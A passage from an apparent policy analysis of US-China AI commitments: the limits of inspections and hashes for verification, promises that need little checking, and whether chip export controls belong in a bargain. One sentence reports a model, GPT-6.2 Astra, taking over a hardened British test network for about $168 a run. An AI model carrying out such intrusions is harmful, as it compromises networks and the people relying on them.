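Inspections would achieve little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has 400 large data centres, one of which holds a forbidden model, and foreign inspectors may visit 20 a year, chosen at random. They would have a 5% chance of visiting the right one in any year, and about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) over three years. Even there, they would have to recognise the file among all the others, and the operator would need only a few minutes' warning to delete it.

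Training a frontier model is much easier to notice than using one, because it takes many thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town and can be photographed by satellite. But a government that counted chips would learn only that the other side could train a powerful model, not what the model was for. Using a model can take far less computing. When GPT-6.2 Astra took over the hardened British test network, a typical run cost $168, and no inspector could pick out that little computing from a data centre's ordinary business.

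Inspections would also give away secrets. To check whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, an inspector has to test it, and would learn which flaws the model exploits. Developers would worry that inspectors might copy the weights. Pre-positioning is harder still to verify, because even a government that revealed every network its hackers had entered could not prove that the list was complete.

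A *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a file, would solve a small part of this. Almost any change to the file produces a different string. A developer could give the other government the hash of a model that had passed its safety tests. An inspector could later compute the hash of the model on a particular machine and confirm that it was the tested version, without taking a copy. This would not show that the developer had no other models. The Chinese side would also want to know that the hash function was free of the cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December.

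Finally, discovering an attack does not prove that a government broke its commitment. A state can hire contractors, tolerate a criminal gang or route its traffic through hacked routers in a third country. If it uses an open-weight model, even the choice of model gives no evidence of who was behind the attack, because anyone could have downloaded the same model.

#### Promises that need little checking

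Some commitments avoid most of these difficulties, either because the other side can see for itself or because breaking them would hurt the country that made them:

- **Meetings and test messages.** Each side knows whether the other came to the meeting or answered the message.
- **Published methods.** A government that promises to publish how its companies test models has either done so or not. The other side can read the result, although it can't be sure that the companies follow it.
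- **Guarding model weights.** A developer that neglects this loses its own property.
- **Warnings after an accident.** The victim can compare the addresses and times in the warning with its own records. It cannot check for accidents that nobody reported and it never noticed.
- **Human control of nuclear weapons.** Neither leader has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

Limits on state hacking, distillation and autonomous weapons do not belong on this list. The Shenzhen understanding is a borderline case. Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of a major attack, but they may be tempted to automate more of the decision as the time to make it shortens. Nobody outside the command post could tell whether a human had considered the order before approving it.

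Most of the easier promises would do some good even if the two governments never trusted each other more than they do now. But they do not cover the most dangerous conduct, and officials should say so.

### Should chips be part of the bargain?

American officials want to keep chip controls separate from safety talks. Greer left chips off the agenda in September, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Chinese officials keep bringing the controls up. They raised them at Geneva in 2024, as Xi did in Lima, and in early November 2026 China complained about restrictive US trade measures during a video call between Greer and He Lifeng. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) cites Xinhua for that complaint. Still, the Chinese delegation went to New York in September knowing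 that chips would not be discussed, so Beijing does not seem to treat relief from the controls as a condition for talking.

The best argument for separation is that Washington would let chips go to China permanently in return for a safety promise it could not check. Once Nvidia has delivered the chips, a Chinese company can use them to train a hacking model as easily as a chatbot. The promise could lapse suddenly, and the United States might not find out. The Carnegie analysts who reject a "chips for safety" trade are right about this version of it.

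Linking AI safety and chips also means that a dispute over one can end agreement on both. A safety agreement alone might have a 90% chance of surviving the year, for example, and a chip agreement a 70% chance. If the two risks were independent and either failure ended the whole package, the package would have a 63% chance of surviving.

The case for linkage begins with safety measures, such as rules on open-weight models, that burden China more than the United States. Suppose such rules benefit the United States by 3 units and harm China by 2. China will refuse them on their own. If Washington adds chip licences worth 3 to China, Beijing gains 1 overall. The United States accepts if the licences reduce its security by less than 3, and refuses if they reduce it by more. So the two camps differ mainly over how much a given chip concession would harm American security, which depends on which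 chips are licensed and on what terms.

Chips also suit a deal because they are among the few things in this field that inspectors can count. This was partly what the analysts at Fudan University meant when they called chips a readily verifiable test of American sincerity. Americans object because China can see whether a licence has arrived more easily than the United States can see whether a Chinese company has stopped helping state hackers.

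Washington's position is also less consistent than it sounds. It licenses sales of the H200 to China, and Bessent credited Trump's "very firm line" for keeping better chips out of China's reach, which suggests that someone had asked for them. American officials already bargain with Beijing over chips and have declined only to trade them for safety commitments.

A limited link might work better than a grand bargain. The November rule requires licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so American officials could attach conditions to those licences. They might approve a data centre in Malaysia on condition that its operator verified its customers, and that any frontier model trained there went through agreed tests of its ability to help with biological weapons before its developer published the weights. The chips would stay outside China, and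 the United States could withdraw the licence if the developer broke the terms, which avoids the problem of permanence. Chinese pride would still be an obstacle, because Beijing would see American officials setting the terms for Chinese laboratories. Beijing might accept if both countries had helped to write the tests, and the AI Dialogue could usefully work on that.

Such a link would have little value if Chinese companies no longer needed foreign computing power. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, but as a defender of the controls he had an interest in saying so. If he is right, Washington has time to find out whether a limited trade is possible; otherwise, the offer will lose its value sooner than American officials expect.

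The incident channel should stay out of any such bargain, because it is most useful when other contacts have broken down. It is poorly protected at present because it came out of trade negotiations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but AsiaOne reports that its fate was still to be decided at their next meeting, due in Miami in mid-December. If the truce lapses and the trade negotiators stop meeting, the channel may have no one to run it, since no one else has publicly taken charge of it. Giving it to officials outside the trade talks would not require either side to make concessions on chips.
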